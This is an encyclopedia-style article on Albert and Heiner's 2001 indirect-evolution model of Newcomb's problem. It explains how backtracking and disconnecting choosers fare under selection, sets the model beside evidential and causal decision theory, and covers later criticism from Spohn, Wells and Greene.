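# Albert and Heiner's indirect-evolution approach to Newcomb's problem

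## Newcomb's problem and evolved dispositions before 2001

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how people ought to choose. A person must decide which of two boxes to take after someone else has predicted the decision and filled the boxes to match. Most writers on the puzzle ask what the person should do. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (2001), the economists Max Albert and Ronald Heiner instead compared people who take their own predictability into account with people who ignore it, and asked which group does better and so grows. They concluded that the first group does, and that its members take one box. They combined the philosophers' puzzle with a method that economists had developed to explain why people keep promises.

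### The puzzle and its two arguments

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the problem, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). It reached a wide public through Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*. Many readers wrote in, and Gardner gave their letters to Nozick, whose reply fills most of Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974).

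In the usual version, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing or left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The chooser knows all of this.

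| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes rests on comparing the two choices within each column of the table. The million is already there or it isn't, and in either case the person who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more. Decision theorists call this dominance, meaning that one act does better than another in every possible state of the world.

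The argument for taking one box relies on the predictor's past accuracy. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the person makes. One-boxing then brings $1,000,000 × p on average, and two-boxing brings $1,000 × p + $1,001,000 × (1 − p). At p = 0.9, that is $900,000 against $101,000. One-boxing has the higher average whenever p is above 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Many of Gardner's readers worked out this threshold, and Nozick pointed out that it holds only if each extra dollar is worth as much to the chooser as the last.

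Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. The other 22 suggested some way of cheating or rejected the conditions of the problem.

The argument for one box applies a theory that most philosophers already knew when Nozick wrote, from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Philosophers now call it evidential decision theory, and it scores an act by how good the news would be that one had performed it. For an act a, possible states s, and a utility u(a, s) for each combination, the score is

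V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

where P(s | a) is the probability of the state given the act. Causal decision theory, which philosophers worked out after Nozick's paper and which sides with two-boxing, keeps the sum and changes the weights:

U(a) = Σ Pₐ(s) · u(a, s)

Here Pₐ(s) is the probability that s would hold if one did a, counting only what the act causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the dependence of probabilities on acts as "causal rather than merely evidential". In Newcomb's problem the predictor acts before the choice, so the probability m that the box is full is the same for both acts. One-boxing has an expected payoff of 1,000,000m and two-boxing has 1,000,000m + 1,000, so two-boxing is better by 1,000 whatever m is.

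Many letter writers objected that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and a full box is far more probable given one-boxing. Nozick had formulated that reply himself in his original essay, but dropped it because of cases like the following. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of a hereditary disease, and the gene for it also inclines its carriers towards scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should choose baseball because choosing scholarship would be evidence that he carries the gene. The son's choice is evidence about who his father was but has no influence on it. Nozick concluded that dominance reasoning cannot be set aside just because act and state are probabilistically linked, since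 its legitimacy depends on whether the act affects the state.

He cautioned, though, that a clear case does not settle a hard one just by resembling it, and that anyone who offers such a parallel must also explain why one case is clearer than the other. He asked the same of one-boxers who likened the problem to a game in which the human moves first and openly.

A letter from William Bamberger, an economist at Wayne State University, is especially relevant to Albert and Heiner's later work. He complained that one-boxers compare "the average payoff of those who choose two" with the average for those who choose one, rather than the payoffs open to a given individual. This objection has some force, since a person facing the boxes does not choose which group average to receive. In a theory of evolution, however, the relevant comparison is between group averages, because a type whose members do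 better on average becomes more common. Several two-boxers among the letter writers conceded that one-boxers do better on average. They expected to leave with $1,000 and regretted that rational people would end up poorer than irrational ones, but they did not change their minds.

### Making the predictor a player

Nozick's predictor has no stake in the outcome, but a game in game theory has players who choose and who care about the result. The political scientist Steven Brams took an early step toward a game-theoretic version in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (1975), which showed that the prisoner's dilemma has the payoff structure of a "symmetricized" Newcomb's problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each do better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated.

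The amounts in Newcomb's problem can illustrate the link. Two people in separate rooms each have $1,000 in front of them, which they may take or leave. Each also receives $1,000,000 if the *other* leaves the thousand. If both leave it, each gets $1,000,000. If both take it, each gets $1,000. If only one takes it, that person gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each person therefore faces the payoffs in the table above, with "the other leaves the thousand" in place of "the box is full".

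Brams then applied Newcomb's assumption of predictability to both players, treating one as a leader and the other as a follower, and argued that this offers a way out of the dilemma. With the sums above, suppose the follower cooperates, leaving the $1,000, exactly when he expects the leader to do so, and predicts the leader's choice correctly with probability p. The leader's calculation is then the same as the one-boxer's, so he has a reason to cooperate if p is above 0.5005. But the follower needs a further reason to reciprocate, because he can still gain $1,000 by defecting when he expects the leader to cooperate.

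There is a similar gap in Newcomb's problem when the predictor has preferences. Suppose the predictor wants only to be right but learns nothing about the chooser beforehand. Two-boxing is dominant, so the predictor expects it and leaves the opaque box empty, and neither side can gain by changing only their own choice. Sobel, in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, examined versions in which both parties would prefer that the chooser take one box and the predictor foresee it. Only some versions are like this, depending largely on what the predictor wants. In these versions, the chooser would gain from a visible trait that made one-boxing credible.

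### Dispositions that pay

Economists who studied trust had been thinking about traits of this kind. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, used the example of a blush. A blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but where business depends on trust, a person known to blush has an advantage because others can safely deal with him. In Frank's model, tastes emerge because they help people commit to acts that will look unattractive when the time comes. Thomas Schelling had written about preferences as a means of commitment as early as 1960, and in 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari formalized the idea with a method called indirect evolution.

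The method sits between two older ways of modelling behaviour. In a standard rational-choice model, people have fixed preferences and calculate. In a direct evolutionary model they do not calculate at all: each carries a programme for what to do, and the successful programmes multiply. Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt, in *From Teleology to Evolution*, call the second assumption "zero-intelligence" and present indirect evolution as a combination of the two. It runs in a loop:

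1. Each player has an inherited preference or rule of decision, which stays fixed while the game lasts.
2. Players choose sensibly by their own preferences or rules, given what they know about each other.
3. Their choices produce material payoffs, such as money or offspring.
4. Types that earn more become more common, and the next round begins with the new mix.

In the indirect-evolution approach, players act on subjective payoffs, which may include guilt or pride, but only material payoffs affect which types spread. Guilt therefore survives only if the behaviour it causes leads to gains in money or offspring.

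Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000), in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, set this out in a game with two moves. The first player decides whether to trust the second. If she does not, both get a modest sum. If she does, the second player can reward her trust or exploit it. Some convenient numbers, chosen to fit their conditions, are:

| | First player | Second player |
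|---|---|---|
| No trust | 4 | 4 |
| Trust, then reward | 7 | 7 |
| Trust, then exploitation | 0 | 10 |

A second player who cares only about material payoffs will exploit the first player's trust, because exploiting it yields 10 points and rewarding it yields 7. The first player foresees this and withholds trust, so both get 4 points instead of 7. A second type of second player feels guilt equivalent to losing 5 points if he exploits trust. Exploitation is then worth only 5 points to him, so he rewards trust and gets 7.

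If first players can see which type they are facing, they trust guilt-prone second players and refuse the others. The guilt-prone earn 7 and the others earn 4, so the guilt-prone type spreads. Once trusted, a guilt-prone player still gives up 3 points by keeping faith, since he could get 10 by breaking it. He comes out ahead of the opportunist because his disposition got him trusted.

The result depends heavily on how visible trustworthiness is. When first players know only the share of trustworthy people in the population, they trust if 7 times that share exceeds 4, so the share must be above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Above this threshold, first players trust everyone, and the trustworthy share falls because opportunists earn 10 while trustworthy players earn 7. Below it, first players trust only by mistake. Both types otherwise earn 4, but a mistake gives an opportunist 10 and a trustworthy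 player only 7. With occasional mistakes, trustworthiness therefore dies out from any starting share. Güth and Kliemt (1994) had analysed this setting in *Competition Or Co-Operation*.

Between these extremes, Güth, Kliemt and Peleg let the ability to detect types evolve as well. Suppose a detector reduces its owner's payoff by 0.5 a round and each player moves first half the time. While trust is the default, detection is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of the population is untrustworthy. Trustworthiness spreads only while more than half the players can detect types. The population therefore has a balance point, with half the players able to detect types and three quarters trustworthy, but it never settles there. When trustworthiness is common, detectors are not worth having and become rarer. Untrustworthy players then prosper, detection becomes worthwhile again, and the cycle repeats,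 a process that models leave out if they simply assume types are visible.

The method was used to study retaliation as well as trust. Retaliation looks pointless once the harm is done, but Guth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, found that types with an incentive to retaliate can still have greater reproductive success.

### Albert and Heiner

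Heiner and Schmidtchen (1995), in *Rational Cooperation In One-Shot Simultaneous Pd-Situations*, studied prisoner's dilemmas that two people play once, moving at the same time. If each player can forecast the other's actual choice better than chance, there may be equilibria in which each cooperates if and only if he expects the other to, as well as the familiar one in which both defect. With the sums of money in Newcomb's problem, the forecasts could be only slightly better than chance, because leaving the $1,000 has the higher expected payoff when it is associated with an increase of more than one in a thousand in the probability that the other person leaves theirs.

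Heiner and Schmidtchen say explicitly that their players respond selectively to a forecast rather than cooperating out of a "disposition" to do so. The 2001 paper is closer to Frank and Güth on this point. Its predictors foresee a choice by observing the chooser's type. The types differ in how they calculate expected utility, whereas Güth's players differ in what they want.

Albert and Heiner's paper came out in 2001 as the year's first discussion paper from the Center for the Study of Law and Economics at Saarland University, in the same series as Heiner's earlier paper with Schmidtchen. The journal *Homo Oeconomicus* published Albert and Heiner's paper in 2003 (volume 20, pages 161 to 194), when Heiner was at the James Buchanan Center for Political Economy at George Mason University in Virginia. It cites Brams, Frank, Güth and Kliemt, and Heiner and Schmidtchen, along with Robert Aumann's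 work on correlated equilibrium and Ken Binmore's *Playing Fair*. Albert later worked with Güth on an experiment about whether people are nicer to nicer people, and in 2017 he published a critique of Bayesian rationality.

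## The 2001 model: two types of chooser and how selection treats them

Albert and Heiner begin with two populations, predictors and predictees. Predictors forecast the predictees' choices and decide whether to put the million in the opaque box. Predictees decide whether to take one box or both. Each game randomly pairs a predictor with a predictee.

Random pairing gives every kind of predictee the same mix of predictors. If one-boxers could seek out generous predictors, or happened to live among them, they might do well for that reason alone. In large populations, random pairing also makes a second meeting unlikely, so a predictor cannot rely on what the same person did last time.

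The predictor relies on the predictee's type, an inherited way of making decisions that the predictee cannot change. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who compares the model with his own theory in *Dependency Equilibria*, reports that Albert and Heiner label the two types "greedy" and "temptation resistant". The labels are only illustrative. Albert and Heiner describe a person as acting on a "motivation package" of beliefs, desires and a criterion for deciding, and the types may differ in the criterion alone, so a greedy predictee need not like money any more than a temptation-resistant one does.

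The puzzle depends on the assumption that both types have the same beliefs and desires. If one type felt enough shame about taking the extra $1,000 to outweigh the money, people of that type would leave the transparent box alone whatever the predictor had done, and their one-boxing would need no special explanation. Under the assumption, any difference in behaviour has to come from how the two types calculate.

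Each type gives off a signal, and the predictor reads it. Take first the case in which predictors never misread it. A round then runs as follows:

1. The predictor observes the predictee's type and works out what someone of that type will do.
2. The predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty.
3. The predictee, who cannot see inside, takes one box or both.
4. Both collect their payoffs, and types that earn more become more common in the next generation.

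### How each type calculates

Under the Backtracking Principle, people take their own predictability into account when they calculate expected utility. A backtracker works out, for each choice, what a predictor who had foreseen it would have done. If she takes one box, the predictor will have expected that and filled it. If she takes both, the predictor will have expected that too and left the opaque box empty. In thousands of dollars, her comparison is:

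- one box: 1 × 1,000 + 0 × 0 = 1,000
- both boxes: 0 × 1,001 + 1 × 1 = 1

She takes one box.

Under the Disconnection Principle, people ignore their predictability. A disconnector has some opinion about the opaque box, say that it is full with probability p, and uses the same p whichever choice he is considering:

- one box: 1,000 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 1,000p
- both boxes: 1,001 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1,000p + 1

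He takes both boxes because the second figure is larger by 1 for every p. In this problem, the two principles give the same sums as evidential and causal decision theory.

A disconnector may know all about the predictor's record. In Spohn's version of the puzzle, the predictor is right in 95 per cent of cases, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. A backtracker uses that figure to calculate an expected payoff of 950 for one box and 51 for both. According to the causal argument for two-boxing, as Spohn presents it, people cannot apply the 95 per cent figure to their own two options, however well it describes everyone else. Spohn credits Henry Kyburg with the argument that this difference between the statistics and the probabilities people should use in their own case is central to the problem.

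A disconnector can be right about the box and still stay poor. One who sets p at 0.9 expects 901 thousand from taking both boxes but gets 1 thousand. Another, who has watched how people like him fare, sets p at 0 and correctly expects 1 thousand. Experience can teach the first to think like the second, but each will still take both boxes, because doing so adds a thousand at every value of p.

The backtracker's forecast also comes true, since she expects 1,000 and receives it. She never tests her other figure, the 1 she assigns to taking both boxes. If she somehow took both after the predictor had recognised her type, she would receive 1,001, because the predictor responded to her type and a slip at the last moment would not empty the box. On this way of imagining the alternative, the Backtracking Principle gives the wrong figure for the choice she rejects. Whether that counts against the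 principle depends on what one holds fixed when imagining her doing otherwise, which is part of the dispute over causes.

### What the predictors gain

A predictor who had to pay the million himself and gained nothing from being right would never fill the box. Backtrackers would then earn 0 and disconnectors 1, so selection would favour two-boxing. The model therefore needs predictors who gain from accuracy.

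Suppose that a predictor earns one point for a correct forecast and none for a wrong one, and has no wish to reward or punish anyone. The one-point figure is an assumption for the arithmetic, and any reward for accuracy that exceeds his cost of filling the box leads to the same behaviour. He fills the box for a backtracker, whom he expects to one-box, and leaves it empty for a disconnector, whom he expects to two-box.

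Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, also treats the predictor as a player and needs only minimal assumptions about the predictor's payoffs. The outcome depends on the chooser's confidence in the predictor, which Weber measures by a probability the chooser assigns to the order of the moves. A chooser who values every dollar equally takes one box if that confidence exceeds a threshold, and both boxes otherwise. In Albert and Heiner's model, two choosers with the same beliefs can choose differently, because one calculates by backtracking and the other by disconnection.

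### The growth of the backtrackers

When predictors read types correctly, every game ends in one of two ways (payoffs again in thousands of dollars):

| Predictee | Opaque box | Choice | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracker | Full | Opaque box only | 1,000 |
| Disconnector | Empty | Both boxes | 1 |

If evolution rewards high payoffs, as Spohn summarises the result, only the temptation-resistant type will survive. How quickly this happens depends on how earnings translate into numbers. As an illustration, let each type grow in proportion to what it earns. If backtrackers make up a share s of the predictees in one generation, their share in the next is

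s′ = 1,000s / (1,000s + (1 − s))

If one person in every hundred is a backtracker, the weights are 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for backtrackers and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for disconnectors. The next generation is therefore about 91 per cent backtrackers, and the one after that is 99.99 per cent.

That speed comes from the extreme assumption that a person's whole reproductive success depends on one encounter with a predictor. If everyone also earns $10 million from the rest of life, a backtracker's total is $11,000,000 and a disconnector's is $10,001,000. Selection still favours backtrackers, but their advantage is about 10 per cent, and they need 49 generations to grow from 1 per cent to more than half of the population.

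The outcome is also the same from any starting point. A lone backtracker among disconnectors earns 1,000, and a lone disconnector among backtrackers earns 1, because each predictor responds to the person he faces, regardless of how common that person's type is. Backtrackers therefore have an advantage even when they are rare, and a few disconnectors cannot spread once backtrackers are established.

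All of this requires predictors to respond differently to the two types. Albert and Heiner state this condition at the start of their result: "Given predictability, evolution favors the Backtracking Principle." If predictors fill the box equally often for both types, the ranking reverses, because disconnectors get the million as often as backtrackers do and an extra thousand every time.

According to Spohn, a manuscript that Heiner and Albert wrote with Dieter Schmidtchen in 2000 extends the approach to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In this more complex account, both players give off signals, and each acts on his own type and the signal he receives. Evolution favours a type that cooperates conditionally.

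### Would selection produce the predictors too?

Very few predictors need to read types for backtrackers to come out ahead. Let a fraction r of predictors do so, and let the rest treat everyone alike, whether they fill the box or not. A backtracker gains 999 over a disconnector when the predictor is a reader and loses 1 when he is not, so her average advantage is

999r − (1 − r) = 1,000r − 1

This is positive as soon as more than one predictor in a thousand reads types.

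The predictors can also evolve by the same growth rule, scoring one point for each correct forecast. Suppose that at the start 1 per cent of the predictees are backtrackers and 1 per cent of the predictors are readers, while the other predictors always leave the box empty. The readers have almost no advantage at first, because a predictor who expects everyone to two-box is right 99 times in 100.

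| Generation | Backtrackers among predictees | Readers among predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 51% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 92% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 22% |
| 5 | 99.998% | 99% |

Backtrackers multiply first because they gain from the few readers they meet. Once backtrackers are common, predictors who always expect two-boxing do badly, and readers replace them. In this example, selection among predictors produces the predictability that backtrackers need.

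If reading a predictee's type reduced a predictor's payoff by 0.01 points, it would stop being worthwhile once fewer than 1 per cent of predictees were disconnectors, because a predictor who filled every box without looking would almost never be wrong. Predictors who fill every box would then spread. Disconnectors would begin to gain from this only once fewer than one in a thousand predictors were readers, because until then their expected loss from meeting a reader would exceed the extra thousand. The balance point would have 1 per cent disconnectors and 0.1 per cent readers. The two populations would circle this point without settling on it, as in the trust game of Güth, Kliemt and Peleg, where detection also reduced the payoff. The balance here would be far closer to universal one-boxing than in that game.

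### Selection on acts

A biologist might try a simpler model, in which people inherit the act itself and nothing about them affects the predictor. The predictors' behaviour is fixed, so a fraction f of all boxes is full regardless of who opens them. One-boxers earn 1,000f on average and two-boxers earn 1,000f + 1, so two-boxing spreads at every value of f.

Selection favours two-boxing whether the boxes are full or empty, though two-boxing may spread slowly. If every box is full, one-boxers earn 1,000 and two-boxers earn 1,001, so under the proportional rule two-boxers need about 4,600 generations to grow from 1 per cent to half the population. If every box is empty, one-boxers earn nothing and vanish in a single generation.

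This is the dominance argument in evolutionary form, and given its premise it is correct. The two models have the same boxes and sums of money but differ in what a mutation changes. When a child of disconnectors is born a backtracker, the predictor can see the difference and changes what he puts in the box, so the child gains 999. When a mutation changes only whether the child takes the second box, the predictor can't detect it and does what he would have done anyway, so the child loses 1 by leaving that box.

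Selection can also favour one-boxing when people inherit the bare habit of taking one box instead of a rule of calculation. If predictors can see who has the habit, those who have it earn 1,000, the same as backtrackers. For selection to favour one-boxing, the inherited trait, whether a habit or a rule, must affect both the choice and the predictor's response.

A rule has an advantage over a fixed habit when circumstances vary. Suppose that in half of all encounters a predictor who reads types decides whether to fill the box, that in the other half a coin toss decides, and that people know which kind of encounter they face. A backtracker takes one box in the first kind and both in the second, where her choice carries no information about the contents. Someone with the fixed habit always takes one box, and a disconnector always takes both.

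| | Facing a reader | Facing a coin toss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracker | 1,000 | 501 | 750.5 |
| Habitual one-boxer | 1,000 | 500 | 750 |
| Disconnector | 1 | 501 | 251 |

The backtracker does best because she gives up the thousand only when her disposition to do so has already brought her the million. She earns only $500 more per round on average than the habitual one-boxer, but her lead would grow if she met readers less often.

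## The model's causal analysis and the dispute over rational choice

Backtrackers reason as if taking one box had caused it to be filled, so their success can seem to require that a choice affect the past. Albert and Heiner included an explicit causal analysis to show that their result "does not rest on unusual causal assumptions".

### One graph, three comparisons

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. The parts of the model form two chains that start at the same node:

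- type → signal → prediction → contents of the opaque box → earnings
- type → rule of calculation → choice → earnings

In the model, causes always precede their effects. The choice and the prediction do not affect each other, because the predictor acts first and the predictee cannot see what he did. They still match because the predictee's type causes both. A barometer and a storm are linked in the same way. Low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the rain, so holding the needle still would not prevent the rain.

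If half the predictees are backtrackers and predictors never misread a type, the graph allows three comparisons between one-boxing and two-boxing.

An observer can sort people by what they did, which statisticians call conditioning on the act. Everyone who took one box is a backtracker with $1,000,000, and everyone who took both is a disconnector with $1,000.

The observer can instead intervene on the act by imagining that they guide each person's hand after the predictor has filled the boxes. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, describes the standard procedure for interventions, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which deletes every arrow leading into the variable one sets and leaves the rest of the graph alone. The choice then carries no information about the type, so half the boxes are full whichever choice the observer imposes. One-boxing brings 0.5 × 1,000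 + 0.5 × 0 = 500, and two-boxing brings 0.5 × 1,001 + 0.5 × 1 = 501.

Finally, the observer can imagine setting a person's type at birth. Nothing in the graph comes before the type, so there is no arrow to delete, and the change affects both chains.

| Comparison | Formula | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act | Σ P(t given a) · u(a, t) | 1,000 | 1 |
| Intervening on the act | Σ P(t) · u(a, t) | 500 | 501 |
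| Intervening on the type | u(a(t), t) | 1,000 | 1 |

Here t is the type, a is the act, a(t) is what type t does, and u(a, t) is what a person earns by doing a after the predictor has read type t.

Selection follows the third comparison, between types, because children inherit types. The first comparison, between acts, gives the same figures only because everyone in this example does what their rule recommends. If one person in ten of each type slips and does the opposite after the predictor has filled the boxes, the average one-boxer earns 900 and the average two-boxer 101, while the average backtracker earns 1,000.1 and the average disconnector 0.9. Slips narrow the gap between the acts but slightly widen the gap between the types, since a backtracker who slips earns 1,001.

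Albert and Heiner's causal claim therefore holds, because the third comparison needs only arrows that run forward. But a causal decision theorist can accept the whole graph and still take both boxes. Pearl's method gives a definite answer once someone has said what to vary, and, as the online essay *Decision theory* points out, it does not specify which node should represent the agent's options. A person standing before the boxes can still vary her act but not the type she was born with.

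### Does a type's success make its choice rational?

One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart. The philosopher David Lewis answered that rational people have no chance of getting rich when someone rewards irrationality in advance. Wells develops that answer in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a case called Bluecomb, which uses the usual boxes, but an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. Blue-eyed Blue always takes one box and green-eyed Green always takes both. Blue grows far richer despite giving up $1,000 each time by leaving the second box, and Green could not have done better by choosing differently.

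Wells argues that Newcomb's problem has the same structure. If the predictor scans people's brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have, one-boxers are rich because the predictor gives people with that property a chance at the million, and their choice to take one box only costs them money.

In Albert and Heiner's model, the inherited type replaces the brain property. A backtracker chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and a disconnector between $0 and $1,000. Each would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes, but only the disconnector does so. A causal theorist can therefore say that the backtracker's disposition is a good one to be born with but leads her to act irrationally. Trustworthy players in Güth's trust game were in a similar position once others had trusted them.

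Wells does not claim that wealth is never evidence of rationality. It is good evidence when everyone has the same opportunities, and he constructed a game in which everyone does and the evidential theorist ends up poorer. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The player may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying has no effect on the contents. A predictor has forecast whether the player will pay, and he controls a light:

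- If the box holds the cheque and he expects the player to take it for free, he turns the light on.
- If it holds the bill and he expects the player to pay, he turns the light off.
- Otherwise he tosses a coin.

The player may look at the light before deciding, or give up $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

With a perfect predictor, an evidential theorist who sees the light on calculates that she is certain to gain $3,000 by paying for the box, because a paying player can see the light on only if the box holds the cheque. She calculates that taking the box for free would gain her $2,667 on average. If the light is off, she calculates that she would lose $3,667 on average by paying and $4,000 by taking the box for free. She would therefore pay in either case, and she knows this in advance. Paying for the box loses $2,000 on average, so she instead gives up $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then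 takes the box for free, for an average loss of $1,000. The causal theorist looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

The coin gives no one an advantage, so the difference in wealth comes from the decisions. If backtrackers calculate as evidential theorists do in this game, selection would favour disconnectors in a world full of such games.

Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) gives the one-boxers a better argument than the taunt. He compares decision theory to testing medicines, where a researcher varies one thing and observes the effect. Two-boxing earns $1,000 more if the researcher varies the act, but if the researcher varies the decision theory that people use, those whose theory recommends one-boxing earn almost $1 million more. Greene thinks the second experiment is the right test of rationality, because it is odd to count a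 person's rationality as an obstacle to her goals.

This test separates the 2001 model from Bluecomb. Adopting a new decision theory would not change Green's eye color or fill the box, but a disconnector born with the other rule would give off a different signal and find the box full. Greene also sets aside cases that reward or punish people simply for holding a theory, such as one in which a demon kills causal theorists, because they have no bearing on the theory's merits. Albert and Heiner's predictors meet this condition because they use the type only to forecast the choice and would also fill the box for a habitual one-boxer.

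Another of Greene's conditions is a bigger problem for the model. His experiment starts at the moment when a person can adopt a decision theory. If the prediction came before the person's birth, he says, the experiment would test an "agent generator" and not the agent's own rationality. Albert and Heiner's predictees can never adopt a rule, because they inherit one and keep it. By Greene's standard, their model shows that evolution does well to produce backtrackers, but not that backtracking is rational.

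Spohn made much the same objection in 2003. He wrote that he would be "lucky, or not lucky, in the evolutionary lottery", and that the question of which type he ought to adopt would never come up. In a footnote he recorded Albert's reply that he and Heiner did not need the evolutionary setting and could turn their account into one about individual rationality. Spohn granted that this would change the terms of their disagreement.

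Albert's later work suggests why he thought so. In *Why Bayesian Rationality Is Empty, Perfect Rationality Doesn't Exist*, Albert (2009) observes that economists call principles of rationality normative and then explain why following them is in a person's own interest, an explanation he thinks they should take seriously. He argues that committing to a principle would be irrational if its intrinsic appeal were the only argument for it, so "it should be rational to be rational". His 2017 paper *How Bayesian Rationality Fails and Critical Rationality Works* cites the Newcomb model. In *Critical Rationalism and Decision Theory*, Albert (2018) repeats that a theory of decision is binding only if following it serves the decision maker.

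The Disconnection Principle does badly by this standard. Suppose a disconnector is offered a pill that would make him a backtracker before the predictor examines him. Taking it would cause the predictor to fill the box, so by his own causal reasoning he should pay up to $999,000 for it. Following his principle would thus lead him to abandon it. A causal theorist can reply that the pill is worth buying, but that this changes nothing for someone who reaches the boxes without having taken it. By then he can no longer get the million, and taking the thousand dollars is in his interest. Albert's standard requires rationality to make the agent better off, but the two sides disagree about when to measure the benefit.

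### What a backtracker knows about herself

A backtracker might notice which type she is. If predictors never misread types, she can infer that the opaque box is full. She would then get an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes, and her choice can't give her any further evidence about the contents.

Philosophers call this the tickle argument. It comes from a thought experiment in which smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke. A smoker who feels the desire (the "tickle") already has evidence of the gene, and smoking adds no further evidence. Ellery Eells applied the idea to Newcomb's problem in 1982. As Spohn explains it, whatever causes a choice does so through the chooser's beliefs and desires, so someone who is aware of those learns nothing more about the cause from the choice itself. Evidential decision theory would then also recommend taking both boxes.

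Whether this works depends on how certain the backtracker is. As an illustration, let one person in a hundred of each type slip after the predictor has filled the boxes, and let the backtracker use her choice as evidence of her type:

| Her confidence that she is a backtracker | Expected from one box | Expected from both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 990 | 11 |
| 99% | 999.9 | 501 |
| 99.9% | 999.99 | 910.8 |
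| 99.9999% | 1,000.0 | 1,000.9 |

If she is 99.9 per cent sure of her type, she still takes one box, because finding herself taking both would be a sign that she had misjudged it. She takes both only when her doubt falls below about one in 100,000. People seldom know their own minds that well, though someone who can watch herself calculate might. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, examines models in which a person's beliefs change during deliberation. Other writers had used such models against the tickle argument. Huttegger finds that, on an adequate account of rational deliberation, the tickle argument succeeds for some deliberative processes, though he presents this as a modest proposal.

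If it does succeed, a self-aware backtracker who updates on everything she knows will take both boxes. A predictor who works out what people like her do will leave the opaque box empty, and she will earn 1. To keep the million, she has to keep considering what the predictor would have foreseen for each choice, even though she already knows what he did foresee. Her position resembles a variant of the puzzle in which both boxes are transparent. Greene notes that evidential and causal theorists alike take both boxes there and tend to end up poor. With full self-knowledge, the Backtracking Principle therefore keeps its evolutionary advantage only if it departs from evidential decision theory and requires people to turn down the $1,000 even when they know the million is theirs.

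A backtracker who updates on everything she knows could also try to avoid learning her type. Wells calculates that an evidential theorist facing a 90 per cent reliable predictor would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking inside the opaque box before choosing, and the backtracker has the same sort of reason to stay ignorant.

The statistician Radford Neal would not count a backtracker who is certain of her type as facing Newcomb's problem. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) lists the conditions for a genuine case. One is that nothing the chooser knows, including an early inclination towards one box, should affect how likely she thinks the prediction is to be right given either choice. The backtracker fails this condition because she knows that the prediction is right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both. If Neal is correct, her perfect self-knowledge gives her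 a different, easier problem.

### One-boxing within causal decision theory

Spohn's 2003 paper immediately follows Albert and Heiner's in the same issue of *Homo Oeconomicus*. He called them his "closest allies" because he too wanted to justify one-boxing without strange causation. He had defended two-boxing for more than twenty years. Two-boxers usually answer the taunt that one-boxers end up richer by saying that the problem rewards irrationality. By 2012 this answer sounded self-pitying to Spohn, who wrote that it "must be poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality".

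His argument is easiest to follow in the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised in 1983. A scientist offers a person $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness and no lasting harm. A machine reads the person's intention at midnight, and the reward does not depend on whether she drinks. At noon she has no reason to drink, and if she foresees this, it is hard to see how she could form the intention. Spohn replies that she should evaluate the decision rather than the drinking, because a firm decision made before midnight causes both the reward and the drinking. The money outweighs the sickness, so she should decide to drink and then drink without reconsidering.

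He treats Newcomb's problem in the same way by adding the chooser's "decision situation" to the causal graph, meaning the beliefs, desires and intention that produce the act. There are two ways to connect it to the prediction:

- Some earlier factor causes both the prediction and the decision situation. Eells drew the graph like this, and two-boxing is then rational, because the decision has no effect on the box.
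- The decision situation itself causes both the prediction and the act. One-boxing is then rational, because deciding to take one box is what leads the predictor to fill it.

If the second graph is right, leaving out the decision situation makes an arrow appear to run backwards from the act to the prediction. Spohn attributes this apparent arrow to the common cause that the smaller graph omits. He still thinks that people with the smoker's gene should smoke, because the gene causes the cancer, and that they should refrain only if the *desire* to smoke caused it.

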